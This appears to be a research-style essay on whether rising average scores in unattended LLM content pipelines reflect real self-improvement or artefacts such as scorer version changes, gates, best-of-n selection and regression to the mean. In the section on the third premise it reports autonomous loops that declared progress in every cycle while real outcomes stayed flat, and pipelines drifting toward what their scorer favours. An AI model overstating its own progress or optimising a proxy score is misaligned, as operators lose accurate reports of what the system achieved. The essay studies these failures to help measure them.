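# Rising quality scores in unattended LLM content pipelines: self-improvement or measurement artefact?

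## How a pipeline scores its own work, and what a rising average is taken to prove

An unattended content pipeline is a program that repeatedly calls large language models (LLMs) to plan, write, score, revise and publish text without human intervention. Operators run these pipelines for weeks or months at a time to fill blogs, company websites and reference libraries. Human editors review few of the pieces, so operators judge quality mostly by the score that the program assigns to each piece and records in a log. The average score often rises between the early and late phases of a run. This rise alone does not show that the system has improved itself, although that is the natural interpretation. How much more evidence is needed depends on how the scores are produced.

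### One cycle of the loop

A cycle starts with a brief, a short instruction that fixes the topic, audience and tone. A typical example in SourcePress' *Core Concepts*, part of the manual for a content-generation tool, asks for a 600-word post on vector databases for backend engineers, direct in tone and with no marketing language. A person may write the briefs in advance, or another program may produce them. Chedal's *Autonomous AI Content Pipeline* describes a setup at the company Fountain City where a separate research agent (an LLM that can use tools and work through several steps) derives briefs from search data and competitor analysis. The pipeline sends the brief to a writing model, along with research notes, style rules and anything stored from earlier pieces, and the model returns a draft.

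The draft then goes to the scorer, which is usually a language model together with its prompt, written rubric, version and settings. SourcePress keeps the rubric in a separate file, which specifies a score between 0 and 1 with a brief critique on each dimension. Up to 0.4 of the total is for accuracy, meaning that the tool's store of facts supports every claim. A second file holds an example of ideal output for the model to compare against. The model generates text that includes a number, and the program copies that number into the log, so the score is not a direct measurement of quality. Changing the rubric's wording, the example or the model can change the score the same draft receives.

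The draft then goes through a gate, a rule that passes only pieces scoring above some threshold. Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, use a gate at the end of a pipeline that turns research papers and technical documents into short how-to entries for AI agents. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scores each entry from 1 to 5, and only entries that pass go into the library. The 114,565 that passed average 3.91. Sha and colleagues call the score an internal signal, not external validation, and that description fits any score a pipeline gives its own work.

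A pipeline may discard a piece that fails or return it to the writing model. A contributor to Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketers, distinguishes a gate, which shows whether a draft passed, from a scoring loop, which also shows why it failed and what would fix it. In a scoring loop, the critique goes into the next prompt, the writing model produces a new version, and the scorer scores that version. At Fountain City, an article that scores low for expertise and trustworthiness goes no further until rewriting has strengthened it. A scorer becomes an in-loop scorer once the pipeline uses its numbers or comments to select, revise or learn. A held-out scorer may score the same pieces, but its output never reaches the pipeline.

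After publication the program writes a note to memory. Whatever one Fountain City article establishes enters a shared knowledge base at once, so that, as Chedal puts it, "Article 30 has access to context that article 1 did not." This memory consists of files, and the model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous research*, ran a physics project through 47 separate LLM sessions. Each session began with a fresh context (the text a model has in front of it) and shared only files on disk with the others. If such a pipeline has learned anything, the lesson is in those files, where somebody can read it, delete it and see whether the next piece gets worse.

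### What "no human feedback" rules out

"No human feedback" means that no person's judgement of the pieces reaches the program while it runs. Nobody edits a draft, rates one, or rewrites a prompt after reading a bad one. People may still have written the rubric, picked the example of ideal output and set the threshold. An auditor may also grade a sample of published pieces every month, as long as the grades don't feed into the prompts. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition. Its "self" allows teacher models, verifiers and automated evaluators, as long as the loop runs on its own after deployment.

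Real systems vary in how closely they match this. Sha and colleagues describe a top stage of autonomy at which people only set goals, audit periodically and handle exceptions, and their own pipeline takes in sources and produces entries without manual intervention. Handling an exception gives the pipeline feedback on its writing if a person reads a weak article and changes the instructions, but not if they only restart a crashed image generator. Huang's pipeline ran unaided for most of its phases, but a person supplied technical knowledge when it failed to reproduce published results.

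Fountain City is even further from unattended self-improvement. Somebody spends about ten minutes on each article, supplying context and reviewing, and the designer spends roughly an hour a day building and testing new parts. His policy is to respond to each fault with a permanent change to the system. Over the period he describes, the cost of the writing and review calls rose from $2–5 per article to $8.50 as he added a stage that catches duplicated ideas, a step that stores knowledge and an independent editorial agent. If the average score in a system like that rose, the designer's work and the larger budget would be the first explanations to check, well before self-improvement by the pipeline.

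### A published claim of a rising average

The technology blog Toolbrain.net provides an example of the claim. Its operator had 19 timers generating posts around the clock and had published 82 posts of very uneven quality in ten days. The operator describes the remedy in *Build Log*, under a headline about a rise from 67% to 78% in four days. A pre-flight check, introduced on 8 May 2026, blocks any post that lacks certain features, including a code block, a table, two internal links and two external ones. A scoring script and automatic fixes followed on 12 May. The average score rose from 67.2 for 7–11 May to 78.4 for 12–16 May. The share of posts scoring 80 or above rose from 8% to 35%, and the share below 60 fell from 25% to 5%.

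The scorer is a rule-based Python script, not a language model. It weights readability at 20%, depth at 30%, structure at 20%, actionability at 20% and originality at 10%, and its depth score counts external links, data points and code blocks. The check therefore requires some of the same things that raise the score. That overlap can't by itself explain the jump on 12 May, because the check had already been running for four of the five "before" days. This also means that the "before" figure is not a clean baseline. The automatic fixes are a more likely explanation. One of them restores missing code-block tags, and if the script finds code blocks by their tags, a repaired post scores higher even though its wording hasn't changed.

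The scoring script didn't go live until 12 May, and the log doesn't show how the posts of 7–11 May got their scores. The operator may have run the script on them afterwards or used an earlier version. The log also doesn't include the number of posts behind either average. It is hard to tell how unattended the blog was, because the operator wrote in an earlier *Build Log* about the same site that research and writing were still manual.

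The operator credits scripts that a person built and never claims that the blog improved itself, but does infer from the higher average that the posts got better. People make the same inference about learning pipelines, and they usually go on to conclude that the system itself caused the improvement.

### What would count as self-improvement

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, give the idea a formal shape. They write an agent at time *t* as a pair:

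Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

The first member, θ, stands for the trained parameters of the language model. The second, Σ, is the scaffold, which covers everything durable around the model: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Separately from both, Xₜ is the passing state of the current job, such as an intermediate plan, and normally disappears when the job ends. Self-improvement is then an update of the form

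Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; E)

where E is a signal that the agent itself produced by running (a critique, a test result, a proposed edit) and U commits a lasting change to θ or Σ. A change in X alone doesn't count.

A pipeline that rents its model from a provider generally does not change θ, so it can change only the scaffold. The formula also describes a kind of change without requiring that the change improve anything. Adding that requirement gives a definition one can check against a log: self-improvement is a gain on new tasks, at equal budget and with the same underlying model, caused by something the pipeline itself changed and kept.

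That definition matters mainly for what it excludes, such as revision, which can improve a project without improving the model that wrote it. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), LLM writers produced projects, LLM graders marked them and suggested changes, and the writers revised. The average score rose from 59% in the first round to 76% in the last, with 13 of those 17 points coming after the first round of feedback. Part of the rise came from projects escaping rules that give a submission zero overall, which can add many points at once. The projects may well have been better at the end, but the writers had not improved. A writer given a new project would start from the same level as before, unless something from the revision had gone into its prompt or memory. Yang and colleagues also exclude one-off refinement from self-improvement,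 because they require continuity, meaning that later rounds have to build on earlier ones.

Publishing only the best drafts is a different case, because the writing need not change. Suppose a pipeline used to write one draft per brief and now writes four and publishes the top scorer. The published average rises, but the typical draft is no better than before. If the pipeline found this rule by itself and wrote it into its own control logic, it would satisfy Ren and colleagues' formula. It would still fail the "at equal budget" condition, because four drafts cost about four times as much as one, and the early version of the pipeline would have done just as well with the same money.

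If the provider replaces the model behind an unchanged product name, every piece may improve overnight without the pipeline having contributed. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026), a test of agents that are supposed to learn from their own experience, rules out this kind of gain by keeping the model's weights fixed. Its agents play *Outer Wilds*, a game whose world resets every 22 minutes, so that only the agent's knowledge carries over. One agent's share of correct answers to 164 questions about the game world grew from 14.6% to 26.8%. Yet by the eighth episode, the evidence that the agent cited from its own play supported only 59% to 68% of its correct answers. Even in this controlled setting, part of the final score has no demonstrated link to what the agent saw.

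Testing on new tasks matters most when a system has used a score to choose between versions of itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system called AIDE² that proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days and accepted seven, while the current version's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. This rise is far better documented than a blog's, but the researchers do not treat it as evidence of progress beyond the benchmark that produced it, because the same grade determined which rewrites were accepted. They use other benchmarks to test for broader progress.

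### The inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument starts from one observation, that the average score in the late phase is higher than in the early phase. It then needs four premises:

1. The scorer stayed the same.
2. The averaged pieces represent what the pipeline makes.
3. A higher score still means a better piece.
4. The cause is something the pipeline learned.

Only with all four in place does the conclusion follow that the system improved itself.

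If the scorer changed, through a new model version or an edited rubric, the early and late averages are on different scales, and an operator can learn very little from the difference between them. The average can also change under the same scorer if the mix of pieces changes. Sha and colleagues' average of 3.91 covers only published entries, so it excludes the drafts that failed at the gate. Scores also varied by subject, from 3.39 for a miscellaneous technical group to 4.21 for developer tools, so a month with more developer tools entries would score higher even if the writer had not changed.

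The third premise takes the argument from scores to quality, and a pipeline that adjusts itself to its own score for months has plenty of opportunity to drift toward whatever its scorer tends to rate highly. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, report on a consumer web service that ran an autonomous loop for six weeks. The loop judged each of its own cycles by whether it had produced a new way of analysing the problem, and it accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated. Meanwhile, visits, sign-ups, payments and search indexing stayed at zero or flat. This is a single anonymised deployment that used verdicts rather than scores, and Park and Choi offer it only as motivation. In their controlled pilot, an agent edited a sign-up page for simulated users and claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but measured sign-ups failed to rise in 56% of them. The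 simulated users followed a response rule that the researchers had chosen, so the 56% won't carry over to other settings. But in those settings too, a loop's internal record could diverge for weeks from what it is supposed to track.

On the fourth premise, learning is a reasonable guess at the reason for the rising scores, because a pipeline's instructions and memory grow as it runs. It remains a guess until someone rules out the provider's new model, the operator's repairs and the larger budget as causes.

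If one premise of an argument fails, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true. Suppose the average rose by 11 points, and rescoring some old pieces shows that the scorer had become 11 points more generous. The logged rise is then no reason to believe the pipeline improved. It may have improved anyway, perhaps with harder topics over the same weeks hiding the gain. Similarly, a flat average doesn't show that a pipeline learned nothing, since a stricter scorer could have cancelled a real gain. And if the provider shipped a better writing model halfway through, the first three premises may all be true and readers may well be getting better articles, but the claim that the system improved *itself* is unsupported.

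## When the scorer changes

Early and late average scores are comparable only if the same scorer produced both. Operators rarely check this, because a changed scorer still returns plausible numbers. Two preregistered studies from 2026 measured the effect by having older and newer versions of the same models score the same texts. Some upgrades raised the average, and others lowered it, by more than the rises that operators report.

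### What can change

Operators have the least control over the model. A pipeline requests a hosted model by name, and the provider decides which weights and serving software to use for that name. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade student essays through Amazon's Bedrock service, where several names were aliases that could refer to something else the next day. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study because its provider had reclassified it as a legacy version. An operator who loses a scorer this way must either replace it or stop scoring.

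The wording of the rubric matters too, even when its meaning stays the same. Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics and compared how the models ranked from harshest to most generous under each wording. The two rankings agreed well for Portuguese essays, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation), but τ was only 0.56 for English essays. The structure of the scale also had a large effect. When the models gave one overall mark instead of five separate ones, average scores for the same essays moved by up to 0.79 standard deviations (SD), and the direction depended on the model. Temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, mattered much less, moving average scores by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

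Any example of ideal output in the scorer's prompt, like the one SourcePress keeps beside its rubric, is also part of the scorer. A more polished example sets a harder comparison and may lower every score, though neither study tested this. There is better evidence on other material sent to a scorer with a draft. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) paired sound research proposals with lists of defects taken from other proposals. These irrelevant lists lowered Qwen 3.5's scores by an average of 0.95 points and its successor's by 0.30. A pipeline that starts sending fact-check notes to its scorer could therefore shift its average score by an amount that depends on the model version.

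A draft's score can rise even if nobody edits the scorer. As SourcePress's store of facts grows, it supports more claims, so the same draft could score higher for accuracy in the third month than in the first.

### Three ways a scorer can fail

Zhang and Yang describe a scorer with a short formula. A piece *x* has some level of quality on each of several criteria, z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on. The scorer weights these, adds an offset *b*, and converts the total to a score through an increasing function *g*:

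s(x) = g(w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + b)

A new version of the model may have a different offset, different weights or a different *g*. Zhang and Yang call the resulting failures a moved origin, a change in order and a loss of resolution.

Suppose a scorer rates only accuracy and clarity, weights them equally, has an offset of zero and reports the total unchanged. The table gives its scores for four invented drafts before and after each kind of change. In the last column, *g* has become almost flat. It converts a total *t* to 7 + 0.1(t − 6), and the model rounds the result to a whole number.

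| Draft | Accuracy | Clarity | Old score | Offset raised by 1 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Flattened *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7 |
| Average | | | 5.75 | 6.75 | 5.9 | 7 |

The average rises in all three cases, although the drafts have not changed. It rises most with the flattened scorer, which gives every draft the same mark.

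When the scale's origin moves, every draft gains a point and the order stays the same, but a gate set at 7 that used to stop draft C now lets it through. The operator can correct for this by calibration, which means scoring some of the same pieces with both versions of the scorer and working out how to convert between old and new scores. Here, the operator only needs to subtract 1 from each new score.

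Changed weights are harder to handle. Draft A used to beat draft C and now loses to it. Drafts A and B used to tie at 7 but now get 5.8 and 8.2, so no rule can convert old scores to new ones, because it would have to turn the same 7 into two different numbers. Zhang and Yang prove a general version of this. If the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, a single increasing curve converts old scores to new, because the old score already contains the weighted total used by the new scorer. Otherwise, as long as the pieces vary enough on the criteria, every increasing curve puts some pair in the wrong order.

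Scoring the early pieces again with the new version, or using the old version throughout, puts both phases on one scale. However, the choice of version can determine whether quality appears to improve. If a pipeline moved from drafts like A to drafts like B, the old scorer would show no progress and the new one a gain of 2.4 points. The two scorers weight accuracy differently, and choosing between them requires an outside standard, such as human labels.

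When *g* flattens, the scores lose the information that separates good drafts from bad ones, and calibration can't restore it. Zhang and Yang advise withholding such a scorer. A different prompt may make the same model usable again, but the operator would have to test that before relying on its scores.

### Three model upgrades on the same proposals

Many people who build automated research systems assume that a newer model will be a stricter judge. Zhang and Yang tested this on 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers' scores and verified weaknesses were available. They used open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so they could fix the exact version. They compared Qwen 3.5 with 3.6, Gemma 3 with 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2, giving both versions in each pair the same proposals, rubric and settings.

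The researchers preregistered the study in stages, fixing the prompts and analysis code for each stage before any model produced output for it. They set aside 48 proposals as an anchor set, a fixed collection rescored to reveal changes in the scorer. Twelve were clean, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. The researchers then checked the anchor results on a separate pool of proposals chosen without regard to known defects, with 220 for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral.

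Qwen 3.6 scored the pool 0.33 SD higher on average than Qwen 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.43. The shift estimated from the anchors was nearly the same, at 0.31 SD. The upgrade mainly moved the scale's zero point. A pipeline that scored similar proposals and made this upgrade between its early and late phases would log a rise of about a third of an SD even if the writing hadn't changed. On 48 pieces of computer code, however, the same upgrade produced no detectable shift.

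After the Mistral upgrade, the score lost most of its ability to distinguish between proposals. Version 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, and the gap between clean and flawed anchors shrank from 0.73 to 0.24 SD, yet the average rose by 0.45 SD. The written justifications were still specific to each proposal, and when asked only for a list of defects, version 3.2 listed more for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones. An operator who spot-checked the critiques might well have found nothing wrong. Rewording the rubric restored part of the spread. On code, the scores didn't collapse to a single value, although they rose by 0.79 SD.

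Zhang and Yang also report that 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when Mistral 3.2 replaced 3.1. This figure overstates the upgrade's effect, because Mistral 3.1 was so noisy that 38% of its top group changed when it scored the pool a second time. Under 3.2, 93% of proposals were tied, so the tie-breaking rule also filled most of the places in the new top group. After allowing for repeat-scoring noise, Zhang and Yang attribute about 14 percentage points of turnover to the Mistral upgrade, 12 to Qwen's and 35 to Gemma's.

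Of the upgrades, Gemma's changed the average score on the pool least but reordered the proposals most. Gemma 4's average was 0.11 SD lower than Gemma 3's, with an interval that includes zero. However, it scored the third of proposals that human reviewers rated weakest 0.80 SD lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 SD higher. Of the six models, Gemma 4's scores tracked the reviewers' soundness ratings most closely. An operator could therefore have good reason to adopt it, but couldn't compare new scores with old ones.

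Anchors measure the shift on texts like themselves, and a pipeline's output may not be much like them. With Gemma, the shift on the constructed anchor set was 0.30 SD, almost three times the shift on the pool, so an operator who checked only the anchors would have overestimated the shift on the pool. In a later test of two hosted models, checking only the anchors would have underestimated it, because GPT-5.5 scored the anchors 0.45 SD lower than GPT-5.4 did but the pool 0.73 SD lower.

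These results show that a newer scorer isn't always stricter. The clearest shifts in the open-weight pairs were upward, GPT's was downward, and switching between two DeepSeek models raised anchor scores by 0.42 SD. Five pairs are too few to show which direction is more common. An operator who knows only that the scorer was upgraded can't tell whether the upgrade created part of a rise in scores or hid part of one.

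Zhang and Yang tested whether differences in knowledge explained the shifts, for instance because the newer model had already seen some of the papers behind the proposals. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes on each proposal. The notes narrowed the gap very little, and irrelevant notes in the same format narrowed it at least as much. The factual notes covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had verified, so expert notes might do more. Still, giving both versions the same notes is no substitute for calibrating or rescoring.

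### Five version changes on the same essays

Sunkavalli's audit covers writing closer to what a content pipeline produces. Its main material is 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which graders mark from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay three times. The panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the two models' scores differed by more than chance would explain, based on a permutation test.

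The table reports agreement as quadratically weighted kappa, which compares a model's marks with human marks and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Version change | Change in average score | 90% interval for change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
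| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

The Nova upgrade added 125 points, or 12.5% of the scale, to the scores of essays that hadn't changed. On a scale of 0 to 100, that would be 12.5 points, more than the 11-point rise on the Toolbrain.net blog, though the blog used a scripted scorer, so the two are comparable only in size. The two Sonnet upgrades moved scores in opposite directions, so an operator who used the first to predict the second would have got the direction wrong. All the models ran on one hosting service, and Sunkavalli can't separate the effect of new weights from that of new serving software, but the combined effect is what matters to an operator who rents the model.

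Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version would become harsher or more generous while its agreement with human marks stayed practically the same, within 0.02 on the kappa scale. Anyone who monitored only agreement would miss such a change. The prediction failed. No pair passed the equivalence test, and in four of the five the interval for the change in agreement excludes zero. Sunkavalli concludes that version updates are "loud" changes to the instrument.

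That conclusion depends on the choice of statistic. Kappa falls when a model's marks are uniformly too low, whereas an ordinary correlation is unaffected by a uniform shift. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the correlation with human marks rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, while the average score fell by 133 points. The Llama result is also less pronounced than the rest. Its average fell by 71 points, and the data are insufficient to tell whether agreement changed at all. Agreement statistics also require human marks, which a pipeline without human feedback doesn't have. Its log shows only the change in the average, which an operator can easily mistake for a change in the writing.

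### Whether correcting the average is enough

Because the original question is about averages, an operator can sometimes correct for a new scorer by measuring how much it shifts the average and subtracting that shift. Using the essay data, Sunkavalli simulated a switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two scorings of the same group of essays. Without correction, the group appeared to decline by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human marks reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average, although a single calibration would typically be off by several points.

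The repair worked there because the calibration essays came from the same population as the essays it corrected. Zhang and Yang had less success when they fitted a straight line from old scores to new on 24 anchors and applied it to other proposals. Qwen's average gap went from 0.18 SD in one direction to 0.20 SD in the other, and Gemma's grew from 0.06 to 0.74 SD. Part of the problem was that Gemma 3 had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the line's slope. When fitted to 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool, the line removed about four fifths of Qwen's average gap, but in 77% of draws it still missed the researchers' target of removing two thirds of Gemma's.

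An operator who calibrates on early pieces and applies the result to later ones can't draw randomly from the whole pool, and Gemma's figures show how large the resulting error could be. Suppose the early pieces resembled the weakest third of proposals and the late ones the strongest third. After calibrating on the early pieces, the operator would add 0.80 SD to every Gemma 4 score. But Gemma 4 already scores strong proposals 0.43 SD higher than Gemma 3 did, so the late pieces' corrected average would be 1.23 SD above the average Gemma 3 would have given them. Few pipelines improve that much, but a smaller change in quality would produce a smaller error of the same kind.

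Correcting the average also leaves individual scores wrong. Even the line Zhang and Yang fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the scatter in how far individual proposals' scores had moved. For Qwen, much of that scatter is probably noise, because the same proposals' scores didn't move by similar amounts when both versions scored the pool again. For Gemma, the movements were repeatable, with a reliability of 0.81, so the scatter reflects a real change in how the model scores.

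Individual scores matter in a pipeline because they determine which drafts it publishes and which it sends back for rewriting. When the in-loop scorer changes, different drafts pass and different critiques go into the rewriting, so the published pieces change as well as their scores. Rescoring all the published pieces with one version of the scorer puts those from before and after the change on the same scale, but it doesn't show what the pipeline would have published with the old scorer.

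### A precedent from school testing

School testing had the same problem in the 1980s. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a recurring survey of what American pupils know, showed a large fall in reading results between 1984 and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), a technical report on the results, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not rule out changes in how the assessment was run, or estimate from the existing data how much those changes had contributed. A pipeline log has the same limitation if the scorer and the writing changed together and nobody can run the old scorer again.

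Rothman (1988), in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, reported that an expert panel blamed the apparent fall in NAEP reading scores between 1984 and 1986 on changes in the test's design and administration. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard professor of education, objected that the declines were real. NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to find out. The resulting analysis concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, as Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The rest of the apparent fall probably arose because the 1986 test had put the 1984 questions in a different context. NAEP's analysts advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," though they admitted that they still didn't fully understand the results.

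By then NAEP had split its assessment in two because of the 1986 results, as Kolen recounts in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. The main assessment could change as teaching changed, while a separate long-term one kept the same booklets and procedures so that its results remained comparable. A pipeline operator can similarly let the in-loop scorer change and keep a frozen one solely to compare phases. An open-weight model on the operator's own machine is a better frozen scorer than a hosted model, which the provider may withdraw.

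Freezing NAEP's questions didn't keep their difficulty constant. Kolen gives the example of a science question about acid rain that appeared in four assessments between 1978 and 1988. It became easier over that time, presumably because the news covered acid rain more and not because pupils had become better at science. A frozen scoring model could have the opposite problem with a pipeline that writes about current events. Its knowledge ends at a fixed date, so it may mark down correct statements about later events, and the average score could fall while the articles remain just as good.

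## When the average covers different pieces

Even when the same unchanged scorer grades every piece, the early and late averages may cover different kinds of pieces. The pipeline may have started discarding weak drafts, or moved to topics that tend to score well. Either change can raise the average by several points while the writing model, its prompts and its memory stay the same.

### Gates, retries and best-of-n

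Suppose a pipeline's drafts score 70 on average with an SD of 8, and the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). In the early phase the pipeline publishes every draft. Later it has a gate at 70, so half the drafts fail and only the other half count towards the published average. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of everything above a threshold *c* is

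μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / σ

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and Φ(a) is the area under it to the left of *a*. The average above *a* is the integral of zφ(z) from *a* upwards, divided by the remaining area, 1 − Φ(a). The integral equals φ(a) because the slope of φ at *z* is −zφ(z). For a gate at the mean, *a* is 0, φ(0) is 0.399 and the remaining area is 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.80. The published average therefore rises by 0.80 SD, from 70 to 76.4.

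Only a new or stricter gate has this effect. A constant gate raises both averages and can make a real gain look smaller. If the writer improved by 8 points under a constant gate at 70, the published average would rise by only 3.9 points, from 76.4 to 80.3, because the gate had already been removing the weak drafts.

A pipeline can keep generating drafts for a brief until one passes, instead of dropping the brief when its first draft fails. If the attempts are independent and come from the same writer, the published scores have the same distribution as under a simple gate, so the average is again 76.4. The pipeline publishes a piece for every brief but generates more drafts. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that the expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the pass rate. A gate at the mean therefore requires two drafts per published piece on average, and a gate one SD above the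 mean requires about six.

Some pipelines limit retries. According to its manual, Bilt Kontent Engine, a commercial content tool, allows up to three attempts and then sends the piece to manual review. Each retry prompt includes the reason for the last failure, which may make later attempts better than the first. If it didn't, one brief in eight would fail all three attempts at a gate set at the mean, and the published average would exclude those briefs.

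In best-of-n selection, the pipeline writes *n* drafts for each brief and keeps the one that scores highest. EvoBlog, built by the investor Tunguz, generates three posts, picks the best, uses it as the prompt for three more, and repeats. A draft scoring *z* is the highest of *n* if the other *n* − 1 all score lower, so the winning score has the density nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹. The winning score averages 1.03 SD above the mean for four drafts and 1.77 SD above it for sixteen. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same values. If the SD is 8 points, switching from one draft to the best of four raises the average score by 8.2 points.

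Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats selection as a separate way to raise scores from changing a model's weights or prompts, since the generator can stay fixed. Selection also looks different in a log, because a new selection rule raises the average once and the average then levels off. For selection alone to raise scores over months, a pipeline would have to keep raising the threshold or writing more drafts, and going from four drafts to sixteen adds only another 0.74 SD.

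### How much of the gain survives a second scoring

An LLM scorer often gives the same draft a different score the second time. The top scorer of four is therefore partly a draft that the scorer tends to rate highly and partly a draft that happened to get a high score this time. To separate the two, write a recorded score as

s = t + e

where *t* is the average score the draft would get over many scorings and *e* is the chance error in this one. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that recurs when the same scorer scores the same pieces again:

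reliability = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

A reliability of 0.6 is realistic. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.77 for two older OpenAI models, each of which scored every response 50 times.

When *t* and *e* are independent and normally distributed, the expected value of *t* for a piece with recorded score *s* is μ + reliability × (s − μ). If pieces are selected for their high scores and then rescored, their average lead over μ should therefore shrink to its original size multiplied by the reliability. Suppose the recorded scores of drafts for one brief have a mean of 70 and an SD of 8, and the scorer's reliability is 0.6. Picking the best of 4 drafts then gives an average recorded score of about 78.2, a gain of 8.2 points. If the same scorer graded the selected drafts again, they would average about 74.9, a gain of only 4.9.

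The table applies the same calculation to other rules. For the gates, it assumes that the pipeline retries until a draft passes.

| Selection rule | Drafts per published piece | Recorded rise in SD | Recorded rise in points | Points left after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at the mean | 2 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Gate 1 SD above the mean | 6.3 | 1.53 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| Best of 2 | 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
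| Best of 4 | 4 | 1.03 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 1.77 | 14.1 | 8.5 |

Statisticians call the part that disappears the winner's curse. One definition, from *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, is the gap between the selected option's estimate and its true mean. This gap can be as large as the reported progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the record rose 13 times in 2025, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of the top score. Hu and Tang checked the theory on prompts that language models had rewritten. They picked the best rewrite in a batch using only 16 test questions. On other questions, its lead over the batch average was between 1% and 51% of its lead on those 16.

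An operator can remove the curse from a log by scoring the published pieces again and not using the second score to choose anything. Keeping the higher of the two scores would bring the curse back. If scores have an SD of 8 and a reliability of 0.6, their chance error has an SD of about 5, and taking the higher of two scores raises an unchanged text's score by about 2.9 points on average.

The SD in these calculations should be that of the drafts being compared. A gate compares all the drafts it receives, but best-of-n compares only drafts for the same brief, whose scores usually differ less. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored several responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in scores. If the same were true of a log with an overall SD of 8, the SD within a brief would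 be about 4.1, and best-of-4 would add 4.2 points instead of 8.2.

Reliability also falls when the pieces are more alike, because the real differences shrink while the chance error stays the same. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge with a constant error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed. A related coefficient, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied. A reliability calculated on a varied archive is therefore probably too high for four drafts of the same article.

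The 4.9 points that remain after rescoring reflect the scorer's consistent judgement, which need not match quality. If a scorer overrates long introductions, it will probably do so again on the second scoring, and best-of-4 will favour drafts with long introductions even without any learning. Sunkavalli describes a similar measure of reproducibility as "consistency, not correctness." In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), LLM judges chose among computer programs in groups of 16, and unit tests showed which programs worked. Changing one word in the instructions moved Llama and Mistral judges from rejecting too many programs to strongly overrating them, although the programs and the test results were the same.

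### When the pipeline revises only low scorers

Many pipelines send failed drafts back for revision and leave the rest alone. The revised drafts tend to score higher even if the revision does nothing, because a low score is partly bad luck. This is regression to the mean, and the winner's curse is the same effect among high scores.

In the example with a mean of 70, an SD of 8 and a reliability of 0.6, half of the drafts fail a gate at 70, and those drafts average 63.6. If the scorer grades them again, unchanged, their expected average is 66.2. If a log shows first scores in the early phase and scores after revision in the late phase, that 2.6-point rise would appear to come from the revision step.

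If the writing model instead ignores the old text and writes a fresh draft, the new drafts average 70, a recorded gain of 6.4 points. Of this, 3.8 points reflect text that the scorer really does rate higher. The new articles may well be better than the ones they replaced, but the writing model has only produced another typical draft.

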